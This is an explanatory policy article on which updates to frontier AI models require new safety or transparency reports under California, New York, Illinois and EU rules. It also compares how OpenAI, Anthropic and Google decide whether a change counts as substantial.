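# Which Model Updates Require a New Frontier AI Safety Report

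## What safety reports are required, and how do models change after release?

In a frontier AI safety report, the developer of a very capable AI model describes the model, the serious harm it could cause, and what the developer did to measure and limit that harm. California has required developers to publish such a report since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027. In the European Union, companies that follow the official code of practice send a longer, mostly confidential report to a regulator. Each of these duties begins when a developer releases a model and can arise again later, because developers keep changing their models after release.

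Suppose a company runs a chat service on a model it calls version 4, then replaces it with version 4.1, which has had several more weeks of training and writes better code. Whether the company owes the public or a regulator a new safety report depends on which law applies and what the engineers did between the two versions. The name doesn't determine this, since a company can give any model any label it likes.

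### Who must report, and to whom

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model. A frontier model is a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a large frontier developer and must disclose more. Developers publish the report on their own websites, and SB 53 does not provide for any agency to receive or approve it before launch. The act has been in force since 1 January 2026, but its threshold may change because the California Department of Technology must advise the legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether the definitions of frontier model and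 frontier developer still fit the technology.

The law relies heavily on developers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes a bargain in which the state trusts developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies gain the means to check their claims. On this account, safety reports are a large part of the evidence, and releasing a significant update without one leaves that evidence incomplete.

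Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025 and the final, heavily rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The rewritten text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's threshold, revenue cutoff and transparency report almost word for word. As in California, developers must publish the report on their websites. The law covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer it and may write further rules.

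Neither state puts the duty on businesses that merely use somebody else's model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that in New York, a company that only licenses, hosts or builds applications on another firm's model is not a frontier developer. If the chat company in the example rented its model from an AI laboratory, any duty to report would fall on the laboratory. On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state to pass such a law, and it added a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 left out parts of SB 1047, an earlier and stricter Californian bill, including such audits and a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Illinois now requires the audits, and New York has the 72-hour deadline.

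The European rules have two layers. The AI Act is binding law that requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls under the European presumption but outside both state laws. The experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter were uneasy about the European threshold. In a statement accompanying Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, and cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 within a few years.

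The Commission published the voluntary Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter commit to sending a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and says xAI signed only the safety chapter. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted that Meta had announced it would not sign. Meta must still comply with the AI Act.

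It is a little unclear how much protection a company gets from signing the Code. CSET describes a presumption of conformity, under which regulators assume that a company that follows the Code also complies with the Act. However, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) itself states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Act's rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission could not demand information, require access to a model or order a recall until 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

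### The model report, the framework and the incident report

Developers under these rules produce several documents, and news coverage tends to call all of them safety reports.

In California and New York, the report that an update may trigger is the transparency report, which covers a single model. Every frontier developer must give the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way for the public to contact the developer. A large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and any other steps it took to follow its own safety framework. Catastrophic risk is defined narrowly as the risk that a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property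 damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that evades control. Developers may include all this in a system card, the longer technical document that many already publish at launch.

The European Model Report requires more. The signatory must justify in detail why it judged the model's systemic risks acceptable and document how it reached that judgment. It must always consider four risks: loss of control, offensive cyber abilities, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The public sees little of this, because signatories publish summaries only under limited conditions. CSET regards this as a weakness of the chapter, which seems fair if the aim is outside scrutiny.

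A framework, by contrast, covers all of a company's frontier models. In it, the developer sets out in advance which abilities it treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. Large frontier developers must also explain in it how they decide whether an update is substantial enough to need a new transparency report. The framework stays in force from one model version to the next, and a developer can release several models under it.

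A developer files an incident report after something has gone wrong, for instance when a stolen or uncontrolled model has injured someone, whether or not anyone had recently changed the model.

| | California | New York (from 2027) | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on one model | On the developer's website, at or before deployment | The same | To the AI Office |
| Company framework | On the developer's website, with a yearly review | The same | To the AI Office, unredacted, within five business days of its confirmation |
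| Incident report | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | To the new state office within 72 hours | To the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European deadlines come from a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025). According to that summary, signatories must also send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

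### How developers build a model, and what they can change later

A language model consists largely of weights. These are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights. They stay the same while customers use the model, unless the developer trains it again.

Pre-training is the long first stage. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to what comes next. A program then compares that prediction with the real continuation and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The developer repeats this over an enormous body of text and periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Because the weights change at every step, checkpoints from different moments may behave differently. The developer can test or release any of them.

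Pre-training produces a model that continues text. Post-training changes the model's weights again to turn it into an assistant. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring process rates the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make highly rated behaviour more likely. A few weeks of reinforcement learning on programming problems could easily produce the version 4.1 in the example.

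This later work also affects whether the state laws apply at all. Both states add the computing power used in the original training run to that used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Suppose version 4 took 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, and the extra training for version 4.1 took 2 × 10^25. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes version 4.1 a frontier model and brings the company under the law for the first time.

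In distillation, a developer uses a large model, usually its outputs, to train a smaller one that is cheaper to run and has many of the same abilities. The small model has its own weights, and the large model's weights do not change. Training the small model may take far fewer than 10^26 operations. A National Law Review account of the RAISE Act, written before the final amendment, lists distilled models among those the law covers. The final text has no such clause, so whether the law covers them is open to argument.

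Developers can also make a service more useful or more dangerous without changing the model's weights. One way is to give the model tools, such as a search engine, a file system or a terminal in which it can run code. Another is to add scaffolding, which is software that calls the model repeatedly, stores its notes and feeds the results of one step into the next. With a terminal and a good scaffold, a model can try to exploit a software flaw that it could only describe in a plain chat window.

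Inference compute is the computing power that the developer uses for answering rather than training. If the developer lets the model reason for longer, or has it make fifty attempts and keeps the best, performance on hard problems often rises while the weights stay fixed. The system prompt is a standing text that the developer places ahead of every conversation, with instructions about tone, permitted subjects or the use of tools. An engineer can rewrite it in an afternoon, also without changing the weights.

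Changes to safeguards are harder to classify because only some of them alter the model's weights. Many safeguards are separate from the model, such as filters that screen requests and answers, identity checks, and limits on who may use a sensitive feature. A developer can tighten or remove these without changing the weights. But developers also train models to refuse certain requests, and changing that training changes the weights. A company that says it has relaxed its safeguards may have made either kind of change.

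Samwald and colleagues wrote the European Code with such changes in mind. Under its recitals, signatories should consider the surrounding system, the other software around the model and the computing power available at inference, as far as they can reasonably foresee these. Signatories must also run lighter evaluations at trigger points they choose. The Code's suggested bases for these points include training compute, inference compute, user access and affordances (what a model has to act with). The American threshold counts only training compute. The states may still consider other factors, because the threshold determines which models the laws cover but not what counts as a substantial modification of one.

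Updates tend to combine several of these changes. Version 4.1 might include new weights, a rewritten system prompt, a code tool and a looser filter, and a customer couldn't tell which of them changed the model's behavior.

Whether the company must produce a report depends on three questions. The first is whether version 4.1 is a different model from version 4 or the same model in a later state. If it is the same model, the second is whether it has changed enough. Under the state laws this means it was "substantially modified", while under the European Code it depends on the change in risk. The third is whether the company has released it. Under both state laws, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. The AI Act instead refers to placing a model on the market. The chat company's customers are using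 version 4.1, so the company has plainly released it. If the company had kept the same weights for its own programmers, it would not have deployed them under either state law, however capable the model was.

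## When is a model "new" or "substantially modified" under the state laws?

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before, or at the same time as, deploying "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (subdivision (c)). The same condition applies to the basic facts that every frontier developer must publish and to the risk summaries required only of large ones. Other deployments don't require a transparency report.

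SB 53 defines twelve terms in section 22757.11, which Counsel Stack reproduces in full. They include "affiliate" and "property", but not "new", "version" or "substantially modified". A company that wants to replace version 4 with version 4.1 will therefore find no numerical threshold in the definitions and no list of changes that count.

Paragraph (a)(6) of the act does require a large frontier developer to describe in its framework how it determines when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". The word "enough" suggests that legislators saw modification as a matter of degree and chose not to set a threshold. The developer must also comply with the framework it publishes. Suppose the chat company promises in its framework to publish a report for any update that solves a tenth more of its hacking tests. If version 4.1 does so and the company publishes no report,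 it has violated the law by breaking its own framework, even if a judge would have thought the update minor.

A harder case is the reverse, in which the company applies its method in good faith and concludes that version 4.1 is a minor update, but a court disagrees. Paragraph (a)(6) requires a description of the method but does not make the result final, and subdivision (c) imposes the duty to publish without mentioning the developer's opinion. The better reading seems to be that a company can follow its framework exactly and still owe a report. The company would argue that legislators asked for its threshold because they expected companies to set one, and that it had published the threshold for anyone to criticize. A court might well give that argument some weight in a close case.

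Paragraph (a)(6) concerns only modified models. Developers do not have to explain what makes a model new, and there is little to explain if they trained it from scratch. A new frontier model needs a report however little it differs from the last one, but a version of an existing model needs one only if the change is substantial. A model trained from scratch would presumably need a report even if the company sold it as version 4.1.

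### Smaller developers and outside modifiers

A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less does not need a framework, so paragraph (a)(6) does not apply to it, but subdivision (c) does. So it has to work out what "substantially modified" means without an official definition or a published method of its own. If its revenue passes $500 million in one calendar year, it becomes a large frontier developer the next year and must then write down the criterion it has been using.

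One workable rule for a smaller developer would be to publish a new report whenever an update changes something in its last one, for example by adding a language or a new kind of output. But "substantially modified" also determines when large developers must publish risk summaries, and courts usually presume that a phrase repeated within one section keeps its meaning. On that presumption, a smaller developer would also owe a report for an update that made its model much better at finding software flaws. That report might differ from the last one only in its release date, because smaller developers don't have to discuss risk. The consequences of skipping it may also be slight, at least in New York, where the penalty clause names only large frontier developers.

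Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post from shortly before the bill passed, raised the separate question of whose modifications count. A developer may never learn that a customer has retrained its model, and if anyone can download the weights, the person who changes them may be anonymous. The post proposed a sentence exempting original developers from reporting on modifications by unaffiliated third parties. The enacted section has no such sentence, but its wording arguably gives the same result in most cases, because the duty arises when a developer deploys the modified version, and a developer whose customer retrains and releases a copy has not deployed that copy. A developer that runs the retraining for the customer and then hosts the result would have a weaker argument that it need not report.

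### How a court could read "substantially modified"

A court would probably start from the ordinary meaning of the words, under which a substantial modification is a considerable one. That excludes correcting a spelling mistake in a refusal message and includes an update that doubles the model's success rate on difficult engineering tasks, but it leaves most real updates undecided. It also doesn't settle whether to count the weights that changed or measure how much the model's behaviour changed. A developer can shift billions of weights by tiny amounts with no visible effect on behaviour, and it can greatly change behaviour by fine-tuning on a small set of examples that removes the model's refusals.

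The rest of SB 53 helps a little in interpreting "substantially modified". The act counts computing power used for "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", so it treats fine-tuning as a material modification. If "material" and "substantial" meant the same thing, every round of fine-tuning would need a report, and a company would have little left to determine under paragraph (a)(6). Legislators probably meant different things by the two words. The text is mixed on whether new tools or interfaces modify a model. The definition of catastrophic risk refers to harm from a model "in combination with other software", which suggests that the other software is separate from the model. But the act also defines an AI model as a "machine-based system", which sounds broader than a set of weights.

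A court could also consider the law's purpose. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing two days before the Senate's final vote, compares AI developers with tobacco companies that hid what they knew about lung cancer, and presents the transparency report as a way to make developers disclose risks and safety practices at the outset. If that is the purpose, a modification is substantial when the last report no longer gives a fair account of the catastrophic risk. An update that improved the model's poetry would then not need a new report. An update that improved its coding ability might need one, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks. A short fine-tuning run that removed refusals might also need one.

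This reading is probably the most sensible one for the risk summaries that large developers must publish. But a developer may need to test an update to learn whether it has changed the risk, so it would have to do some of the work before knowing whether a report was required. The reading also fits badly with smaller developers' reports, which don't cover risk. And a company could argue for a narrow duty by citing the same committee analysis, which calls the bill "very light-touch" and says it prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures.

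The rest of the legislative history does little to clarify "new or substantially modified." One California Legislature analysis repeats the phrase without explaining it, and another of the Legislature's summaries describes a report for "a new foundation model" and omits modified versions. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, an earlier draft already required reports on "new or substantially modified" foundation models. Legislators later narrowed the bill to frontier models and kept the phrase.

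Another California statute defines nearly the same words. AB 2013, a 2024 law on disclosing training data, is the source of *Civil Code section 3110*, which defines a substantial modification as a new version, release or other update that "materially changes" a system's functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. Under that definition, version 4.1 would almost certainly need a report, because the company retrained it and it writes better code. Most updates that a company thinks are worth announcing would need one too.

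AB 2013 shows what "substantially modified" can mean, but it is weaker evidence of what the phrase means in SB 53. Its definition applies only for the purposes of its own title of the Civil Code, and it concerns systems and services, whereas SB 53 concerns models. Legislators could also have copied the definition into SB 53 or referred to it. Instead, they asked each large developer to explain its own method, which would have been an odd request if a fixed definition already applied. A lawyer who wanted a low threshold would still argue that the same legislature, writing about the same industry a year later, used the phrase in the same sense.

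For a numerical test, one has to look to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have applied to "covered models", those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have produced another covered model. Other altered copies could have counted as "covered model derivatives", which carried their own duties. The bill also defined "post-training modification" broadly enough to include giving a model tools, removing its safeguards and combining it with other software.

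A company that tracks its computing can easily apply such a line. Fine-tuning with 2 × 10^25 operations falls short, and fine-tuning with 4 × 10^25 passes if it costs enough. But the line doesn't measure what the training achieved, and it stays fixed as models grow. The threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations is a quarter of the original run for a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26, but 3 percent for one trained with 10^27. The bill also left some doubt about categories. Read literally, it treated a lightly fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a copy fine-tuned for $1 million fitted neither category unless it was combined with other software.

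SB 53 includes neither SB 1047's fine-tuning number nor its list of tools and safeguards. Lawyers could argue that legislators wanted neither, or that they preferred a general phrase that could cover both. A vetoed bill is weak evidence for either reading. Reading the fine-tuning number back into SB 53 would be especially strange, since Newsom's veto message, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces, criticized SB 1047 for focusing only on the largest and most expensive models.

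A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, which is not the law Illinois enacted, included an explicit risk test. The Illinois General Assembly text lifted the bill's publication requirements if the developer did not reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or in the risk of critical harm between the model and one it had already evaluated. This test is close to the purpose-based reading of SB 53, but it specifies which two models to compare and on what criteria.

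### When an update crosses the compute threshold

All of these readings apply to updates of existing frontier models. If the earlier version wasn't a frontier model, the compute clause alone can determine whether the updated model is a new one, because later training counts towards the 10^26 operations.

A company might release a model after 8 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and later add 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The company owed no transparency report for the first version, but the total is now 1.1 × 10^26, so the updated model is a frontier model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) also reads the Californian and New York definitions as cumulative.

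An update that takes a model over the compute threshold must count as a *new* frontier model rather than a modified one, because the earlier version wasn't a frontier model. The update therefore needs a report even if the change is slight. For example, a model at 9.9 × 10^25 operations crosses the threshold with another 2 × 10^24, an increase of about 2 percent. If the company later adds another 2 × 10^24, it owes a second report only if that update substantially modifies the model.

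Operations from successive rounds of training add up, so a company needs to keep a running total. If it starts from 8 × 10^25 operations and adds 6 × 10^24 every quarter, it reaches 9.8 × 10^25 after three rounds and passes the 10^26 threshold in the fourth, at 1.04 × 10^26. Separate models made from the same base are probably counted separately. If a company makes two specialized models from a base of 8 × 10^25, using 1.5 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune each, the total for each model is 9.5 × 10^25. Neither would be a frontier model, although the company has used 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total.

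A company counts as a frontier developer once it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. If the company in the example planned the reinforcement learning from the start, it was already a frontier developer during pre-training. It could still release the intermediate model without a report, because that model had not yet passed the threshold.

It is less certain how the clause applies to a company that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model. The Out of Control post argued that such companies have no duties under SB 53, but a reader replied that the cumulative clause appears to count the original training run, whoever carried it out. The clause does read that way on its own. However, the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing power "the person has used, or intends to use", which supports the post's reading. A company that licenses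 a frontier model and fine-tunes it with 10^24 operations has itself used far less than 10^26.

### Distilled models

Distillation could instead leave a very capable model below the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations, then uses that model's answers to train a small model with 2 × 10^25. On the natural reading of SB 53, only the small model's own training run counts. That run is a fifth of the threshold, so the small model is not a frontier model.

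The computing power the large model used to write the answers is arguably part of training the small one, but including it would rarely change the outcome. A common rule of thumb is that a model uses about two operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 10^12 weights that wrote 10^12 tokens of training text would use about 2 × 10^24 operations, which brings the small model's total to 2.2 × 10^25.

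A regulator could put the small model above the compute threshold only by counting the large model's training, which would mean arguing that distillation is a material modification the developer applied to a "preceding foundation model". That argument is weak if the small model started from random weights and the large one was unchanged. It is stronger if the developer pruned the large model and retrained the rest, because the remaining weights come from the original run, and its 3 × 10^26 operations then arguably count towards the small model as well.

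New York had a rule for distilled models and then dropped it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, treated a distilled model as a frontier model if the computing for its own training cost more than $5 million. The larger model had to meet the main test for a frontier model, which was more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. A model distilled from another distilled model was therefore not covered unless it met the main test itself. The act defined distillation as any supervised learning that used a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities.

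The March 2026 amendment repealed that whole article and replaced it with text that has California's compute clause and doesn't mention distillation (New York State Senate, 2026). Because New York deleted an express rule on distillation and California never had one, the case for leaving out small distilled models is stronger in New York. Legislators may have replaced the whole article to match California without considering distillation separately. Even so, no remaining wording would cover a distilled model whose own training falls well short of 10^26 operations.

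Some commentary is out of date. The National Law Review account that treats distilled models as covered combines the distillation rule from the December text with the $500 million revenue threshold from the March text, but neither text contains both. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced a threshold based on computing with the revenue threshold.

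A developer can thus release a distilled model that does most of what its frontier model does without owing a transparency report in either state. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection foresaw part of the problem, noting that a model capable of catastrophic harm may need less computing as training becomes more efficient, and that the Department of Technology may recommend definitions based on capabilities.

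### The same trigger in New York and Illinois

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that the RAISE Act, as Hochul first signed it, had no equivalent of the transparency report. It also had no rule for modified versions. A large developer had to have a written safety protocol and appropriate safeguards in place before deploying "a frontier model", and every updated version arguably counted as one. The developer also had to review the protocol each year to account for changes in its models' capabilities.

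New York's amended act adopts California's trigger and, like California's law, doesn't define "substantially modified." California requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" deciding whether a model is substantially modified, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" that decision. A framework that merely promised to judge each update on its merits might therefore be enough in California but too vague in New York. New York's new office might also define "substantially modified" by rule, whereas California's yearly review of definitions doesn't cover the phrase.

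Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same trigger. It repeats the phrase and the compute clause, leaves the phrase undefined, and requires large developers to explain how they decide when a model meets the definition. It also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable. The statute sets a start date of 1 January 2028 for the framework and the audit but gives none for the reporting duty, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) mentions the reports in the same sentence as that date. A fact sheet from the technology vendor Carahsoft lists the act's effective date as 1 January 2027. If that is right, Illinois will require reports on substantially modified models for a year before it requires large developers to explain what they mean by the term. Once the annual audits begin, they must cover compliance with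 the whole section, including the duty to report on updates.

### A new report without new tests

Even when an update clearly needs a report, the developer may not need to test the model again. SB 53 requires a large developer to summarize only the risk assessments it conducted under its own framework. Subdivision (c) doesn't specify any test or require the developer to have run one since the last version. New York and Illinois have the same provision.

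Suppose the chat company's framework requires a full round of risk tests whenever a model's training compute has grown by 50% since the last round. Version 4.1 added only 10%, but the company decides that the model's improved coding ability makes it substantially modified. The company must therefore publish a report, in which it can summarize the tests it ran on version 4 and explain that its framework required no others. It may also report that no outside evaluators took part.

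A critic could fairly reply that the act calls for assessments of the risks "from the frontier model", which here means version 4.1, so tests of version 4 don't count. The company could answer that its reasoned judgment that the old results still hold is itself an assessment of version 4.1, but it would need to say openly that it relied on those results. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that presented version 4's scores as measurements of version 4.1 would be taking a legal risk. The act excuses such a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances.

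The earlier texts were stricter. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, SB 1047 would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause critical harm before deploying it, and to keep the results. The original RAISE Act required large developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. Under the current state laws, a large developer only has to publish summaries, and a smaller one can complete its whole report with information from the product page.

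A company can also run new tests without publishing a report. If it tests version 4.1, finds little change in risk and concludes that the update is minor, subdivision (c) doesn't require it to publish the results. A large developer's public framework will describe how the company makes such decisions in general, but SB 53 doesn't require the company to announce each decision or give its reasons.

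## How do developers decide that a change is substantial?

OpenAI does not define "substantially modified" in the framework it published to comply with SB 53. The framework does explain when OpenAI will update a report for European purposes, which depends on whether the model's risks are still acceptable. Anthropic and Google put more weight on capability in their voluntary policies. All three companies use words such as "materially", "significantly" or "meaningful" without giving a numerical threshold, so someone at the company has to judge whether a change is large enough.

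The safety policy that binds a company under SB 53 may differ from its best-known one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a December 2025 comparison by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, listed twelve published policies, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. For SB 53, however, OpenAI relies on its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, and Anthropic relies on its Frontier Compliance Framework. A test in a voluntary policy shows how the company thinks about updates, but the company must comply with the framework it publishes under the law.

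### OpenAI's test: are the risks still acceptable?

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both frontier models under SB 53 and models with systemic risk under the AI Act. OpenAI treats the European Model Report and the Californian transparency report as one document. It promises to reassess a model and update the report as appropriate if it has good reason to think something has "materially undermined" its case for accepting the model's systemic risks. Its three examples are further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident.

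The test therefore depends on why OpenAI originally accepted the risks. Before deploying a model, OpenAI evaluates it and compares the scores with preset levels that indicate it may have reached a new risk tier. OpenAI has three tiers for each of three risk areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and loss of control. A model in the second cyber tier gives small organizations substantial help, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model in the third tier can use tools to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. OpenAI then accounts for its safeguards and records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail.

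An update that moved a model from the second cyber tier to the third would almost certainly meet this test. Improvement within a tier is harder to classify because the tiers are wide. A model could become much better at finding software flaws without leaving the second tier, and OpenAI could then argue that its original reasons still held.

Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether to update the report for its most capable models. It will consider an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last one, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the European Code. It also says it "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations, for example when it releases an updated model, so its framework doesn't require them.

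The update rule fits California's SB 53 poorly. The rule applies only to models subject to the AI Act. That should include any frontier model that OpenAI sells in Europe, where the compute threshold is lower, but OpenAI has stated no rule for a model it releases only in the United States. A six-monthly check could also come long after an update, but SB 53 requires the report by the time of deployment. SB 53 also has no exception for a developer that plans to release a better model within a month, or for a modified model that is safer than the old one.

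OpenAI could reply that California's law only requires it to explain how it "approaches" the decision, and that its examples of material change do this. That seems a fair defence in California, but it will be weaker under New York's more demanding wording from January 2027. OpenAI doesn't say which person or committee decides whether an update needs a new report. Its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on whether risks are acceptable, and one of its companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC, is responsible for complying with SB 53. OpenAI also doesn't promise to publish a decision that no updated report is necessary.

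### Anthropic's test: is the model significantly more capable?

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) called it the first such plan from a major AI company. In its announcement, Anthropic said the framework sorts capabilities into tiers for several kinds of risk and covers how it protects model weights and responds to incidents. SB 53 requires the framework itself to describe how Anthropic identifies a substantially modified model, but the announcement does not mention this.

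Anthropic has also used similar wording in its proposals for federal rules. In an earlier proposal, it recommended that developers update a system card if the model is "substantially revised". In a December 2025 summary of its federal proposal, it used "substantially modified" instead, without explaining how large a change that meant.

Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, is more specific. Under this policy, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every model publicly available on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic does not promise a Risk Report for each release, but it will publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public. Those earlier analyses must concern chemical and biological weapons,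 automated research, or misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and they may appear in a system card.

If Anthropic decides that an update is not significantly more capable, it doesn't have to announce that decision, but its next Risk Report must still cover the updated model if the model is publicly available. The public would learn about the model's risks within months, though possibly from an analysis that groups it with similar models. OpenAI makes no equivalent promise for updates it considers minor. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, makes judgment calls on how to interpret and apply the company's policy. That officer and the chief executive approve each Risk Report.

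Anthropic's voluntary policy cannot serve as the criterion under SB 53. Anthropic states in the policy that it handles regulatory requirements in separate documents where those requirements go further than the policy or differ from it. A Risk Report can also come up to six months after an update, which would be too late under SB 53 if the update had substantially modified the model.

### Google and other developers

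In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google promises to evaluate a model again when an update includes "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", as quoted by Brittney Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them. Google's trigger looks easier to meet than OpenAI's because a performance gain is enough, whether or not it makes the model riskier. But the promise to run evaluations doesn't commit Google to publishing a report.

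People can still disagree about whether an update meets it. In February 2026, the Midas Project questioned whether Google had followed this rule when it updated Gemini's Deep Think mode, and Google replied that its existing evaluations applied.

METR also lists policies from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, but all of them were public before SB 53 took effect. These companies may have written new documents for the law, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, so the list doesn't show which test they now use to decide that a model is substantially modified.

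| | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Google, Frontier Safety Framework, as Gallagher quotes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Framework for SB 53 and the EU Code | Voluntary | Began as a voluntary policy |
| Type of trigger | Change in risk, plus a check every six months | Capability, plus a report every three to six months | Capability or performance |
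| Question for the company | Do our reasons for accepting the risks still hold? | Is this model significantly more capable? | Are there meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance? |
| Point of comparison | The model as last reported | Every model whose relevant risks the company has analyzed in public | Not specified in the quoted promise |
| Who decides | OpenAI, without naming a person or body for this decision | The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy | Not specified in the quoted promise |
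| What follows | A risk assessment, then an updated report as appropriate | A published analysis | New evaluations |
| If the answer is no | No promise to publish the decision | The next Risk Report still covers the model if it is publicly available | Not specified in the quoted promise |

The table sorts the triggers by what the company looks at, but applying any of them also requires case-by-case judgment. For example, two engineers could agree on every test score and still disagree about whether a gain was "material".

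The point of comparison matters most when a company makes many small updates. Suppose each update raises a model's score on a company's hacking tests by 4 percentage points, and the company treats a gain of 10 points as substantial. No update qualifies if the company compares each version only with the one before, but the third qualifies if it compares each version with the last one it reported on, because the total gain is then 12 points. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic compares a model only with the version before it. In its six-monthly check, OpenAI looks at changes since the last update to the report, and Anthropic compares a new model with those it has already analyzed. SB 53 doesn't specify which earlier version a developer must use.

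### From compute multiples to risk reports

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic uses added compute as a trigger in these documents, but Anthropic once did. Its October 2024 policy called for a comprehensive assessment once a model had gained a fourfold increase in "effective compute", or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Effective compute combines computing power with efficiency. In an example from Anthropic's current policy, three times the computing power and three times the efficiency make a ninefold increase. If version 4.1 of the chat company's model used 10% more computing than version 4, its training would have had to become about 3.6 times as efficient to reach the fourfold threshold. Otherwise the six-month rule would eventually have applied. These rules determined when Anthropic tested a model again, and did not by themselves require a public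 report. The third version of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, introduced regular Risk Reports. Anthropic now uses these and separate analyses of significantly more capable models instead of the two earlier triggers.

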